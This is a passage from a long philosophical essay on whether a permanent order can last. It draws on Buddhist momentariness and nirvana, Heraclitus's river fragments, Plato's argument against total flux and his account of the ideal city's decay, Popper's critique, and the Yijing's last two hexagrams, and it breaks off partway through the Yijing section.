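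Buddhists depended on this distinction. They believed that a person's series of mental and bodily processes had run through countless lives, with no discoverable beginning, and would keep running unless the person followed the path to nirvana. If momentariness were enough to end a series, nobody would need the path. Even the critics who raised the objection about the seed-series assumed that like can keep producing like, since they complained that, on the Buddhist view, a stored seed should go on being a seed for ever.

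The proofs of momentariness also leave the ordinary causes of collapse unchanged. On Vasubandhu's account, wood perishes at every instant whether or not there is a fire, and the fire determines whether more wood follows. Ratnakīrti similarly says that a lump of clay ends as a series when the series of the pot begins. By the same reasoning, the moments of a kingdom perish as quickly in peace as in war, and a conquest, a famine or a bad king determines whether more of them follow. An order that collapses tomorrow and one that lasts forever would both consist of momentary things, so learning that everything is momentary should not change anyone's estimate of whether their own order will last.

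Constant replacement gives an order more opportunities to fail, but the risk at each one is correspondingly smaller. If an order has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the year, and the year is divided into *n* moments of equal risk, the chance of surviving each moment is 0.99 to the power 1/*n*. The chance of surviving all *n* of them is still 0.99, however large *n* is. The order's chance of survival depends on the hazard rate over the year, which the theory of momentariness doesn't supply.

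Some things even last by being replaced. Carpenters have rebuilt the Ise shrine in Japan, usually every twenty years or so, since the late seventh century. The longest interruption came during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when rebuilding of the inner shrine stopped for more than a century.

A Buddhist might reply that the successors are never quite alike. Dharmakīrti's argument seems to presuppose that things produce slightly different effects from moment to moment, and these small differences could add up until an order had changed beyond recognition. But they could also cancel out, or people could correct them, as carpenters do when they measure the old shrine before building the new one. Momentariness makes the full state *s*(*t*) new at every instant, but it doesn't determine whether *D*(*s*(*t*)), the part a planner cares about, changes.

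So the stronger theory of change gives no extra argument against a permanent order. Piyadassi, a Sri Lankan monk, writes in the collection by Nyanaponika and colleagues that people and things never stay the same for two consecutive moments, and that there is "a continuity but no identity". He says that those who try to give an uncertain world a solid basis show "futile enthusiasm". He may be right that the effort is futile, and he goes on to appeal to history in support. But this doesn't follow from the claim about moments, since repairing a dyke can be useful even if the dyke is a series of momentary states.

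Momentariness does threaten the hope that *I* will be there to enjoy the perfected world. Baka wanted to remain in his heaven himself. If Vasubandhu is right, no god lasts more than a moment, and the best Baka can hope for is an endless series of successors who remember being Baka. Vasubandhu's main target was the self, because he thought that belief in a lasting self causes suffering and prevents liberation. Udayana's treatise defended the self, and *The Introductory Part of Udayana's Critique of the Buddhist Doctrine of Momentariness* shows that he took up the theory because it conflicts with a permanent self. Neither of them was predicting what would happen to cities. People who draft a constitution expect it to outlast them, so they have little to lose if Vasubandhu is right.

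### Nirvana and the smashed pot

Nirvana is unconditioned. It never arose, so the rule that whatever arises must cease does not apply to it. After the Buddha's death, the god Sakka recites a verse, still heard at Theravada funerals, which says that component things arise and pass away and that "release from them is bliss supreme". In the *Udāna*, an early text, the Buddha says that there is something unborn, unmade and unconditioned, and that without it there would be no escape from what is born and made.

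One difficulty is that people attain nirvana at particular times and as a result of practice, which makes it sound like an effect. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nāgasena answers that the path leads to nirvana without producing it, just as a man can walk to the Himalayas but can't bring them back with him.

Buddhist schools disagreed about whether nirvana is a real thing. The Sarvāstivādins, whose system Vasubandhu summarised, counted three unconditioned things: space, the cessation that people achieve through understanding, which is nirvana, and the cessation that occurs when the conditions for an event have passed for good. If someone is absorbed in looking at a colour, for instance, they miss the sounds of that moment and can never hear them later. Other Buddhists, with whom Vasubandhu often sided, thought that all three were mere absences. His own test of reality supports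 this view, since he counted only what has causes and effects as real and denied that anything eternal and unchanging could act as a cause. On that view, nirvana lasts forever because it is an absence and has nothing in it that could wear out, much as the missed sound stays unheard.

Nyāya philosophers came to count absences among the things that exist, and they distinguished several kinds. The absence of a particular pot has no beginning, and it ends when a potter makes the pot. When somebody smashes the pot, a new absence begins, which translators call "posterior absence". This absence never ends, because only the return of the same pot could end it, and a pot made from the ground-up sherds would be a different pot.

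Posterior absence therefore has a beginning and a cause but no end, so it seems to contradict Koṇḍañña's rule that whatever is subject to arising is subject to ceasing. A Buddhist can avoid the contradiction by denying that an absence is a thing that arises, and Vasubandhu's proof already depends on that denial. Both sides agree that the pot is gone for good, but they disagree about whether its absence is itself something that exists.

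### A permanent Buddha

Some Buddhists described what lasts as more than an absence. In the Mahāyāna *Mahāparinirvāṇa Sūtra*, the Buddha announces on his deathbed that he is permanent and that his death is only an appearance. This sūtra reached China in two translations in the early fifth century and differs greatly from the Pali discourse of the same name. Earlier Buddhists had taught that it is a mistake to see permanence, satisfaction, self and beauty where there are none. The sūtra adds the opposite mistake, denying that the Buddha and nirvana have permanence, bliss, self and purity.

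The sūtra justifies this reversal with a story about medicine. A bad physician treats every illness with milk, so a good physician has milk banned but later prescribes it to a king who needs it. The sūtra also gives Sakka's verse a new story. In a former life, the Buddha hears a demon recite the first half, on the impermanence of conditioned things, and offers the demon his body to eat in exchange for the second half, on the bliss beyond them.

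The sūtra explains how practice can lead to something permanent by distinguishing causes that produce, as a potter produces a pot, from causes that reveal, as a lamp reveals a pot already standing in a dark room. Practice reveals the buddha-nature that beings already have. Because the sūtra doesn't claim that anyone made something permanent, it is of limited use to the founder of a state. Founders sometimes say that they discovered an eternal law rather than invented one, but they still have to appoint judges to apply it.

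### Does Amitābha die?

The Pure Land is a harder case because it is supposed to have no end, although the scriptures describe it as something that a person planned and brought about at a particular time. In the *Larger Sukhāvatīvyūha Sūtra*, a monk named Dharmākara vows to establish a land better than all others. After ages of practice he becomes the Buddha Amitābha and presides over this land in the west. Its inhabitants have jewelled trees, music and constant teaching, and they never fall back into the hells. In the best-known Chinese version, he vows that he and they will have unlimited lifespans, except for those who choose to leave early to help others. He fulfilled his vows ten aeons ago.

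Another scripture, on the prediction of the bodhisattva Avalokiteśvara's future buddhahood, says that Amitābha's life is immensely long but will end when he enters final nirvana, and that Avalokiteśvara will succeed him. The sixth-century Chinese commentator Jingying Huiyuan took this literally. He held that Amitābha's life is finite, and that people call it measureless because ordinary beings can't count it. If he was right, worshippers who took "measureless" to mean endless made the same mistake as Baka, who thought something very long-lasting was eternal.

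Defenders of the Pure Land tradition resisted. Daochuo (562–645) argued that Amitābha has a "reward body", which a Buddha gains by fulfilling his vows, and that it does not perish. He held that it only appears to withdraw, and that beings with deep enough roots of goodness will go on seeing it. His student Shandao (613–681) argued that a Buddha's entry into nirvana is beyond ordinary understanding, and cited a scripture that compares even nirvana to a magical creation. In a hymn he went further and called the Pure Land itself the unconditioned realm of nirvana.

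If Shandao's hymn is literally true, the rule about conditioned things doesn't apply to the Pure Land. But it is then hard to explain what Dharmākara's ages of work contributed, or how unconditioned trees could have leaves that move in the wind. Tanluan (476–542) had given a more practical explanation in his commentary on a verse treatise traditionally attributed to Vasubandhu. He says that Amitābha's power sustains what is in the land, like a preservative painted on a seed that keeps it from rotting in water or burning in fire but still allows it to sprout. This explanation is consistent with the land having been made, but it makes the land depend on Amitābha, which raises the question of how long he will last.

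The dispute matters less than it may seem to, because the scripture that predicts Amitābha's end also predicts a successor. In broad terms, a Buddha will still preside over a pure land in the west. Besides, most worshippers have hoped to use the land's unusually good conditions to become Buddhas themselves, rather than simply to stay there.

### Can "no more suffering" last?

For a Buddhist, happiness is constructed, and each moment of it needs causes. An absence apparently needs nothing to sustain it, so a permanent end to suffering seems possible even though permanent happiness isn't. Nyāya philosophers relied on a similar idea when they described liberation as complete release from suffering. If a critic objected that liberation has a beginning and so must have an end, they could reply that the destruction of suffering is a posterior absence, and posterior absences don't end.

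But a particular pain has a posterior absence as soon as it ends. Yesterday's toothache will never return, since any new toothache will be a different one, but this doesn't comfort someone whose teeth hurt again today. People want no suffering of any kind to arise. Later Nyāya writers saw the problem and defined liberation as the destruction of suffering in a self that will have no more of it. That condition holds only if the causes of suffering are gone too.

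Smallpox shows the difference. Each patient's illness ended for good, in recovery or death, but this did not prevent the next case. Health workers ended natural transmission in 1977 by breaking the last chain of infection. A year later, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham caught the disease and died. Two laboratories still hold the virus, and people will have to guard against its return for as long as anyone keeps it or can remake it.

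Buddhists say that nirvana satisfies the extra condition because it removes craving, the cause of rebirth, so completely that it can't return, like a palm tree cut down to a stump that can't regrow. Buddhist texts distinguish nirvana during life from final nirvana at death. During life, bodily pain can continue without the craving that made it worse, as the Buddha's back pain did in his old age. At death, the causes of any further experience are gone. On the plainest reading, all suffering ends permanently only when the person's series of processes stops. Critics thought this a poor reward. The twelfth-century poet Śrīharṣa has a character mock the Nyāya version of liberation by saying that the school's founder, Gotama, deserved his name, which can also mean "greatest ox", because he taught conscious beings to aim at becoming like stones. The *Mahāparinirvāṇa Sūtra* offers permanent bliss,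 which is more attractive, but this requires the claim that the bliss was never constructed.

A society cannot have the permanence of final nirvana while it still has living members. Keeping their bodies free from pain takes food, medicine and restraint, which can fail just as the conditions for happiness can. The theory of momentariness does not rule out happiness that continues for ever, if each happy moment reliably produces another. But happiness always needs upkeep, whereas the absence of a particular evil can eventually need none, provided that every source of it has gone. Someone who wants to leave behind at least one permanent improvement therefore has a better chance of doing so by making a parasite extinct than by creating a happy city.

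## Heraclitus's river and Plato's unchanging city

The sentence about rivers that scholars most confidently credit to Heraclitus suggests that some things last because their contents keep changing. He is better known for saying that nobody can step into the same river twice, though he may never have said it. That remark suggests almost the opposite, and seems discouraging for any plan to build a permanent city.

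### Three versions of the river

Scholars cite Heraclitus's fragments by their numbers in Hermann Diels's collection of early Greek philosophers, which Walther Kranz later revised. Diels arranged the fragments alphabetically by the author who quotes them, so the three about rivers appear separately, as B12, B49a and B91.

Fragment B12 comes from the Stoic philosopher Cleanthes, by way of two later writers. Daniel Graham translates it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as "On those stepping into rivers staying the same other and other waters flow." B49a comes from an interpreter of Homer who was also called Heraclitus. In this version, we both step and do not step into the same rivers, and "we are and are not". In B91, from around 100 CE, Plutarch reports that, according to Heraclitus, one can't step twice into the same river or touch a mortal being twice in the same state. Plato had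 used nearly the same words about the river more than four centuries earlier, in his dialogue *Cratylus*.

According to Fronterotta's *Eraclito, il divenire e la dossografia platonico-aristotelica* (2015), Diels and Kranz accepted all three versions of the river fragment as genuine, and so does a recent editor, Serge Mouraviev. Karl Reinhardt, Geoffrey Kirk and Miroslav Marcovich accepted only B12, and Graham and Fronterotta agree with them. B12 is in Heraclitus's Ionic dialect and has his usual wordplay. In the Greek, "the same" can describe either the rivers or the people stepping into them, and the opening syllables imitate rushing water. B49a begins with the same words in a different dialect, and its second half doesn't connect grammatically with its first. Plutarch, the source of the third version, was notorious for quoting from memory. All three versions begin with the word for river,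 which is an odd way to start a Greek prose sentence, so they probably go back to a single original.

Charles Kahn, another editor, thought Heraclitus did write something close to the "twice" version, because Plato and Plutarch agree on it. But Plutarch knew Plato's dialogues well, so the two may not be independent sources. Fronterotta thinks that Plato and Aristotle simplified the original for their own purposes and that later writers copied them.

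Scholars dispute even the length of B12. Mouraviev includes the next sentence in Cleanthes, which describes souls rising as vapour from moisture. This would make the river an image of the soul, with little relevance to cities. Graham (2023), in *Notes to Heraclitus*, objects that the verb for this vapour doesn't appear in any surviving text before Aristotle. Fronterotta also rejects the sentence and suggests that Cleanthes was looking for support for the Stoic theory of the soul.

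The two scholars disagree about whether the versions conflict. Graham argues that if the rivers stay the same, people can step into them twice, so B12 contradicts the famous remark. Fronterotta thinks they are compatible, because Plato meant only that someone stepping in again meets different water, not a different river. Whether the river is "the same" depends on how it is described. If the description records which water is in the river, nobody can step into the same river twice, but if it records only the river's course, people can. B12 mentions both the same rivers and the different waters, while the famous version leaves out one of the two.

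### Total flux and ordinary flux

The radical reading of Heraclitus comes from Plato's *Cratylus*, which reports that he thought all things pass and nothing stays. Cratylus himself, a follower of Heraclitus whom Plato is said to have heard in Athens, complained that Heraclitus hadn't gone far enough, since nobody can step into the same river even once. Aristotle says that Cratylus eventually gave up speaking and only moved his finger.

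Plato and Aristotle give better evidence that Cratylus held the most extreme version of this view, that everything changes in every respect at every moment, than that Heraclitus did. Fronterotta points out that if nobody can step into the same river *twice*, there is a river to step into the first time. As Plato and Aristotle describe it, Heraclitus's flux is a sequence of states that an observer could recognise one by one, while Cratylus's never stays in any state long enough to be recognised. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle even says that Heraclitus believed in one thing that persists through all the changes.

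Modern scholars including Gregory Vlastos, Leonardo Tarán and Jonathan Barnes have defended versions of the traditional reading. Barnes's version is that everything is always flowing "in some respects", which is much weaker than total flux. A city is always changing in some respect because its citizens are always ageing, but it could keep the same laws for a thousand years. Barnes's version is therefore too weak to rule out a permanent city.

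On the other reading, constant change explains why some things last. A river exists only while its water keeps moving, and a living body lasts by taking in food and air and getting rid of waste. As Graham describes the idea, change in a thing's parts supports the constancy of the larger structure, though he is more confident that this holds in some cases than in all. In his review of Marcovich's edition, Graham says that once B12 is accepted as the only genuine river fragment, the radical reading has suffered "a death blow". That seems a little strong, since defenders of the radical reading also rely on Plato's and Aristotle's testimony, but B12 certainly doesn't support it.

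### Fire, barley and the bow

Three other fragments support the second reading. In B30 Heraclitus calls the world-order an ever-living fire that kindles and goes out "in measures". In B31 fire turns into sea, and half of the sea turns into earth and half into a fiery storm. When earth turns back into sea, it fills the same measure as before. So the amounts stay in balance although no particular portion of fire or water lasts. B90 compares this to trading goods for gold and gold for goods, where a merchant's wealth can stay the same while all of his stock changes.

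Aristotle and the Stoics thought Heraclitus expected the whole world to burn up periodically and start again. If they were right, his world would be a case of bounded variation rather than a steady state. But in fragment B30 he says that the world-order "ever was and is and will be", which would be a strange thing to say of something that regularly burns to nothing.

Heraclitus's fragment B125 concerns the *kykeon*, a Greek drink of barley meal mixed into wine or water. He observes that even this drink separates if nobody stirs it. The barley sinks, and although all the ingredients are still in the cup, they no longer make up the drink. In a story Plutarch tells, the people of Ephesus asked Heraclitus how to live in concord. He climbed onto the speaker's platform, sprinkled barley into a cup of water, stirred it, drank it and left without a word. Plutarch took the lesson to be that cities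 stay peaceful when people are content with simple food, but a reader of B125 could equally well conclude that a city, like the drink, needs continual motion to hold together.

In B51 Heraclitus says people don't understand how something at variance with itself can agree with itself, and he compares this to the structure of a bow or lyre. The string pulls the ends of a bow together and the wood pulls them apart. If either stopped pulling, the bow would be useless. Editors disagree about whether he called this structure "back-turning" or "back-stretched". Marcovich chose "back-stretched", but Graham, following Vlastos, prefers "back-turning", because Hippolytus has that word and was the only writer to quote the line with a text of Heraclitus in front of him.

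Unlike the river, a strung bow on a wall keeps all its material and doesn't visibly move, so it shows that stability can depend on opposition without replacement. The barley drink also keeps its material, but it has to be stirred. Heraclitus therefore had several ideas about how things last, and someone designing an institution might use only some of them. For example, a court with two opposing lawyers resembles the bow even if the lawyers are never replaced.

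### How a steady state keeps going

Suppose a stretch of river holds 1,000 cubic metres of water, and 10 cubic metres enter and leave every second. Water then stays in the stretch for 100 seconds on average. If the water mixes thoroughly, the share of the original water left after *t* seconds is *e* to the power −*t*/100, so only about a quarter of one per cent remains after ten minutes. A description *D* of only the river's volume and course stays the same even though the full state *s*(*t*) has changed almost completely.

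The volume *V* changes at the rate *I* − *O*, where *I* is the inflow and *O* the outflow. If both were fixed, they would have to match exactly to keep the volume constant. A chance match would be a poor basis for a permanent order, because an outflow just one per cent too high would remove an extra 0.1 cubic metres a second and empty the stretch in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

Real rivers are more stable because their outflow rises and falls with the water level, which reverses or limits departures from the steady state. In the simplest model the outflow is *kV*, where *V* is the volume and *k* in this example is 0.01 per second. The volume settles at *I*/*k*, where *I* is the inflow, which gives 1,000 cubic metres. If a storm pushes the river above that volume, the excess shrinks by a factor of *e* every 100 seconds. A one per cent cut in the inflow lowers the volume to 990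 cubic metres instead of emptying the stretch.

Heraclitus had no such model, but he thought something keeps the measures in place. In B94 he says that the sun will not overstep his measures, because if he did, the Erinyes, goddesses who punish wrongdoing, would find him out. The river can correct itself only within limits. It can't make up for springs that dry up, and the whole process depends on energy from sunlight, which lifts water back to the hills.

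A steady state can therefore last as long as its supply and means of correction do, possibly forever. So constant change is poor evidence that something is about to end. Even if every drop in the river is replaced within ten minutes, that doesn't mean the river will be gone by evening, because the river lasts by having its water replaced.

### Plato against total flux

In the *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1921), at 181–183, Plato unintentionally supplies a good reply to the radical reading, which might still seem to offer a stronger objection to a permanent city. On that reading, everything changes in every respect, including the city's constitution.

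In Plato's *Theaetetus*, the young mathematician Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception. This can be true only if perceptions are never wrong, and Socrates brings in a theory of flux to guarantee that. If a viewer and the stone he is looking at both change from moment to moment, a later look can't show that an earlier one was mistaken, because it involves a different viewer and a different stone.

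Socrates then asks how much change the theory requires. He distinguishes motion, which includes turning on the spot, from alteration, as when something grows old or changes from white to black. The followers of Heraclitus have to say that everything is always both moving and altering. If something moved without altering, it would be at rest in one respect, and the claim that everything moves would be no truer than the claim that everything stands still.

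If things only moved, people could still say what colour they were. But if the whiteness is itself turning into another colour, it has changed before anyone finishes saying "white". Similarly, seeing doesn't remain seeing, so nobody should call it seeing rather than not seeing. Theaetetus said that knowledge is perception, but if perception is no more perception than its opposite, his answer describes knowledge no better than it describes ignorance. Socrates concludes that, on this view, every answer to every question is equally correct. The flux theorists can't use the words "thus" and "not thus", and he suggests that "nohow" might suit them best.

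The weak point is the step from constant change to the claim that nothing can be truly described. An accelerating car has a definite speed at each instant, and a passenger can truly say that it was doing fifty at noon. John McDowell, a modern commentator, suggested that Plato was relying on the idea that no one can identify a patch of white once it has become another colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* objects that this rules out only identifying the patch *again*, since one could still identify it for the instant before it changed.

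Plato's defenders can answer that the passenger's report depends on many things that don't change during the journey, such as which car it is and what "fifty" means. Under total flux, these would change too. A shorter argument is that unrestricted total flux contradicts itself, because a thing that changes at every moment in every respect is always in flux, and that is a respect in which it never changes. A defender of flux could restrict the doctrine to qualities such as colour and position, but other facts would then stay fixed, possibly including those that matter to a founder.

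Sedley (2003), in *The Collapse of Language*, thinks that commentators have misunderstood what Plato was trying to show. On his reading, Socrates shows that in the changing world of Heraclitus's followers, no answer to a question can be true rather than false, so there can be no definitions. Yet Theaetetus has offered a definition that presupposes such a world. Socrates doesn't show that the followers must stop talking. They have already chosen to give up words such as "be" and "this", and they talk in riddles because they think riddles suit a changing world.

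Sedley's narrower conclusion is enough to undermine total flux as an objection to a perfect state. Someone who says "your just city will not last" is answering a question, and means that answer to be true and the founder's to be false. To say that the city has lost its justice, they must also be able to identify the same city at two different times and use "just" in the same sense both times. If every answer is equally correct, "the city will last forever" is as correct as "the city will fall next year", so a follower of Cratylus can't tell the founder that he is wrong.

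The objector could borrow the founder's stable descriptions for the sake of argument, but would then have to use them to show that the city fails. Total flux would no longer support the objection, and the objector would need evidence about wars, inheritance or corruption.

Plato's argument doesn't rule out slower change. Someone can say without contradiction that every city eventually loses every feature its founders cared about, as long as enough stays fixed in the meantime for the sentence to mean something. This gradual loss is a much more serious threat to a permanent city, and Plato accepted something like it in the *Republic*.

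### A city built to resist change

Scholars called Unitarians think Plato always believed that perceptible things are in flux, and that he attacked only the idea that *everything* is. Other scholars think he changed his mind about perceptible things late in life. If the Unitarians are right, Plato's problem in the *Republic* was how to make a city, which is perceptible, keep to an unchanging pattern.

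Plato's solution begins with education. In the *Republic*, Socrates and his companions design a city with three classes: philosophers who rule, soldiers who help them, and farmers and craftsmen who supply everyone. The first two classes, the guardians, own no private property and hold wives and children in common, so they have little to quarrel over. They must keep out wealth and poverty, because each leads to innovation. They let the city grow only as far as it can remain united. Above all, they guard against new kinds of music, because Socrates believes that a change in musical modes always unsettles the most basic political customs. The change seems harmless at first because it looks like play, but it spreads into people's characters, then their business dealings and finally the laws.

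To give the new city a clean start, its founders would send everyone over the age of ten into the countryside and bring up the children themselves. The city would always need some people who understood its constitution as its founders did. Written laws wouldn't be enough, because someone would have to know what they were for.

Like Heraclitus's river, Plato's city would keep its form through constant turnover, and it would have a way of correcting departures from that form. Rulers die and others replace them. If guardians have an unpromising child, they must send it down to another class, and they must promote able children from below. Socrates even says that good education and good natures improve each other from one generation to the next, so a city that starts well keeps getting better.

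### Why even this city must decay

At 546a, Socrates asks how such a city could ever fall and imagines the Muses answering. In Paul Shorey's version, from *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), the Muses say that the city will be hard to shake, but "for everything that has come into being destruction is appointed", so it can't last for all time. Benjamin Jowett's translation of *The Republic* is plainer: "everything which has a beginning has also an end".

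This is very close to Koṇḍañña's rule that whatever is subject to arising is subject to ceasing, and it has the same gap, since a beginning doesn't logically require an end. Plato himself made an exception in the *Timaeus*, where a divine craftsman tells the lesser gods that anything joined together can be undone, but that only someone wicked would want to undo what is well made. The gods had a beginning, but they will last because their maker wants to preserve them and can. So the city is in danger because its guardians are human rather than divine, not simply because it had a beginning.

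The Muses explain how those guardians fail. Human beings, like plants and animals, have seasons of fertility and barrenness, and the guardians arrange matings at the right times to breed good successors. However wise they are, they have to work out the timing by "reasoning combined with sensation", and one day they will get it wrong. Their children will be inferior, but the best of them will still take office. These new rulers will neglect music, then physical training, and will judge badly which children belong in which class. Fighting will break out between those who want land and gold and those who want to keep the old constitution. They will compromise by dividing up the land and enslaving the farmers and craftsmen whose freedom they used to protect. The result is a military state like Sparta, which is followed by oligarchy, democracy and then tyranny.

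The Muses express the right times for human births through a number that Cicero used as a byword for obscurity. James Adam, a Victorian editor of the *Republic*, calculated it as 12,960,000. The passage describes it as both a square and a rectangle. The square is 3,600 by 3,600, and the rectangle is 2,700 by 4,800. The rectangle's shorter side is a hundred times the cube of three. Its longer side is a hundred times 48, which comes from the diagonal of a square with sides of five. That diagonal is the square root of 50, or roughly seven, and 48 is both seven squared less one and 50 less two. Adam took 12,960,000 to be a number of days, which makes 36,000 years of 360 days each.

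It is unclear how seriously Plato meant this story. He says that the Muses are speaking in a mock-tragic style, teasing their listeners as if the listeners were children. But the story gives a reason to think that the hazard rate won't shrink to zero, which the Buddhist argument from dependence did not. If rulers can only apply their knowledge through perception, which is never exact, there will always be some risk of a mistake, however long the city has lasted.

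One mistake is fatal to Plato's city because it produces both bad children and rulers who judge children badly. Otherwise the city could correct the mistake by moving badly placed children to another class. The river can recover because a fall in its water level doesn't damage whatever makes the outflow respond to that fall. The city's problem of producing its own bad judges is more useful to recognize than the general rule about beginnings and endings. It doesn't depend on Plato's ideas about breeding, since any institution that trains and chooses its own supervisors runs the same risk.

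Aristotle complained in the *Politics* that the rule that nothing lasts applies to everything, so it can't explain how the best constitution in particular breaks down. He also objected that if the changes form a cycle, tyranny ought to lead back to the ideal city. The first complaint is a fair criticism of the rule, but less so of the story about the guardians' children, which depends on how this particular city chooses its rulers.

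### Popper's charge and the replies

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper accused Plato of trying to stop change by political means. Plato grew up during the long war between Athens and Sparta, in which Athens lost its empire and, for a time, its democracy. According to Popper, he took from Heraclitus the idea that all things are in flux and added that social change is almost always decay. He then modelled a state that doesn't decay on the unchanging Forms, the perfect patterns that he thought perceptible things imitate. In Popper's view, the result was a closed society in which a ruling caste controls breeding, music and belief. Popper read Plato's passage on decay as an explanation of how past cities fell, and thought Plato hoped that a ruler with the right knowledge could break the law of decay.

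Ronald Levinson, in *In Defense of Plato* (1953), accused Popper of slanting translations and quoting passages out of context. Context can matter a great deal, as in the *Laws*, where the main speaker calls change extremely dangerous but makes an exception for change from something bad. A planner could accept this warning against losing what is good and still reform nearly everything in an actual Greek city, as the *Republic* proposes.

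Other defenders deny that the *Republic* is a political programme. Near the end of Book 9, Socrates says that it makes no difference whether the city exists anywhere, because a person can use it as a pattern for their own soul. Julia Annas has argued that the book is mainly about why individuals should be just. Leo Strauss went further and thought Plato was showing his readers why a perfectly just city is impossible. Shorey, writing before Popper, read the sequence of declining constitutions as a description or satire of departures from an ideal, not as history. If he was right, Plato wasn't proposing a historical law of decay that people had to overcome.

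The passage at 546a also counts against a simple version of the charge, since someone who thought he could stop change forever wouldn't have the Muses announce that he can't. But it doesn't clear Plato altogether, because he could have accepted that the city would fall and still tried to suppress every innovation until it did, just as a doctor tries to keep patients alive knowing they will all die. The rules on music suggest that he would have. Reading the city as only a pattern for the soul doesn't help his defense much either, because Socrates also insists that the city is possible, though difficult, and explains how to begin.

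Popper's best argument concerns error more than flux. He thought political philosophers should ask how to prevent bad rulers from doing too much harm, instead of who ought to rule. Plato's city has no good way to prevent this harm. Once the mistimed generation takes office, no court or assembly can remove them, and the farmers who might notice the decline have no say in government. So the measures that protect the constitution from innovation also protect the bad rulers' mistakes. Popper may have been wrong about why Plato wanted stability, but protecting these mistakes would make the city less stable even by Plato's own standards.

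### What each reading permits

Under total flux, no order lasts, whether good or bad. But nobody could describe an order in total flux, so a critic of utopias couldn't describe how one fails. H. G. Wells, who appealed to Heraclitus against finished utopias, needed a milder doctrine of change.

The second reading permits a lasting order, provided something in it keeps changing or pulling against something else. Aristotle reports that Heraclitus criticised Homer for a line wishing that strife would vanish from among gods and men, objecting that there would be no harmony without high and low notes, and no animals without male and female. On this view, a perfected city without opposition would be like a bow with a slack string. Aristotle similarly criticised the *Republic*, saying that making a city too unified is like reducing a harmony to a single note. Plato might have replied that his city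 does contain different notes, since he compares the agreement of its classes to a harmony. But he wanted the classes to agree about who should rule, whereas the harmony Heraclitus saw in a bow requires both sides to keep pulling.

Heraclitus supported civic order. He told people to fight for their laws as they would for their city wall, and he thought human laws draw their strength from a single divine law. He also trusted the few over the many, and told the adults of Ephesus to hang themselves for banishing Hermodorus, the best man among them. On his principles, a constitution could stay in force for centuries if rivalry among its citizens helped maintain it.

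Heraclitus doesn't provide a way to tell useful opposition from the destructive kind. In B53 he calls war the father of all things and says that it made some people free and others slaves. An election and a civil war both set citizens against each other, but only the election is likely to leave the constitution in place. To tell them apart, a founder needs something like the river's feedback, in which a disturbance brings about its own correction. Parties that accept defeat and try again at the next election have this feedback, unlike armies that expect to be massacred if they lose.

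Heraclitus expected only the world's order to last forever, and in B30 he says that no god or man made it. It therefore never came into being, so Plato's rule that whatever comes into being must perish doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't need trained guardians. A city could imitate the river's balance, but its citizens would have to maintain that balance themselves.

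## The Yijing, whose last hexagram is "not yet complete"

The people behind the Yijing were thinking about governments, which, unlike Heraclitus's world-order, need founders and upkeep. They had the recent fall of the Shang dynasty in mind. In the 11th century BCE the Zhou, a people on the edge of the Shang kingdom, overthrew the dynasty and claimed that Heaven had given them its mandate, the right to rule China. The Great Commentary links the Yijing to this change of dynasty and asks whether the book's maker was not "familiar with anxiety and calamity". The Zhou had good reason to be anxious because they knew a dynasty could lose the mandate.

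### How six lines make sixty-four figures

A hexagram is a figure of six lines, read from the bottom up. Each line is either unbroken ("strong") or broken ("weak"), so there are 2⁶, or 64, possible hexagrams. Readers also treat a hexagram as two three-line figures, called trigrams, one above the other. The eight trigrams stand for things such as fire, water, thunder and wind.

Each hexagram has a name, a "judgment" on the whole figure and a statement on each line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tradition credits the judgments and line statements to King Wen, who led the Zhou before the conquest, and to the Duke of Zhou. A diviner builds a hexagram line by line with yarrow stalks or coins, and any "changing" lines turn it into a different hexagram.

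Three of the Ten Wings matter most here, and they differ somewhat on whether anything lasts. The Tuan comments on the judgments, the Sequence commentary explains the order of the hexagrams, and the Great Commentary discusses the book as a whole.

### Already complete

The name of hexagram 63, Jiji, means "already across", as in crossing a river, and so "already complete". By convention, unbroken lines belong in the odd positions and broken lines in the even ones. Lines one and four, two and five, and three and six also form pairs, and each pair should have one unbroken and one broken line. Hexagram 63 alternates between unbroken and broken lines from bottom to top, so it satisfies both rules. It is the only hexagram with every line in its proper place. It also has fire below water, which Online Clarity, a website for people who consult the Yijing, compares to a pot on the boil.

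Hexagram 63, "After Completion", is the closest the book comes to a picture of a perfected order, but its judgment is guarded. James Legge's version, at Chinese Text Project's *Ji Ji*, predicts success "in small matters" and good fortune at the beginning, but adds that "there may be disorder in the end". Legge supplied the word "may"; the Chinese has only four characters here, meaning beginning, good fortune, end and disorder. *63. Ki Zi [After Completion]*, which uses Legge's old spelling of the name, sets his translation beside four modern ones, and none of them has "may". Redmond's reads "Begins auspiciously, ends chaotically."

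The Tuan gives two reasons for the disorder. People stop, which Legge takes to mean that they stop making an effort, and the course that led to order has run out. If stopping is the cause, a government that never relaxed could stay in good order indefinitely, but if the course itself runs out, effort can only delay the end. The Chinese doesn't clearly settle the matter, because the remark about stopping reads like a conditional ("stop, and there is disorder") and the remark about exhaustion follows as if to explain it. Another of the Wings advises the superior man to think of trouble that may come and guard against it. This favours the reading based on effort, since the advice would have less point if he could do nothing about the trouble.

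The line statements describe people who have succeeded and now need to be careful. A driver drags back his wheel. A king takes three years to subdue a border region, which is enough to tire him out, according to the commentary. In Legge's version someone keeps rags ready in case his boat leaks and stays on guard all day, although Whincup and Redmond translate the rags as a padded jacket. In the top line someone's head goes under water, and the commentary reads, "how could such a state continue long?"

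Online Clarity compares the judgment with a poem in the *Book of Songs*, in which King Wen warns the Shang that they are about to lose Heaven's favour. In Arthur Waley's translation, the opening stanza ends "To begin well is common; / To end well is rare indeed." The poem and the judgment use the same words for beginning and ending, but the words are common, so the overlap doesn't prove that either writer knew the other's work. The warning to the Shang also applied to the Zhou as soon as they took power.

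### Why the book goes on

Hexagram 64, Weiji, "not yet complete", reverses every line of hexagram 63, so no line is in its proper place. Fire is above water, where neither can act on the other. The judgment describes a young fox that gets its tail wet when it has almost crossed a stream. But the parts of a good order are all there, in the wrong positions. The judgment opens with success, and the Tuan, in Chinese Text Project's *Wei Ji*, notes that every line still has a partner of the opposite kind.

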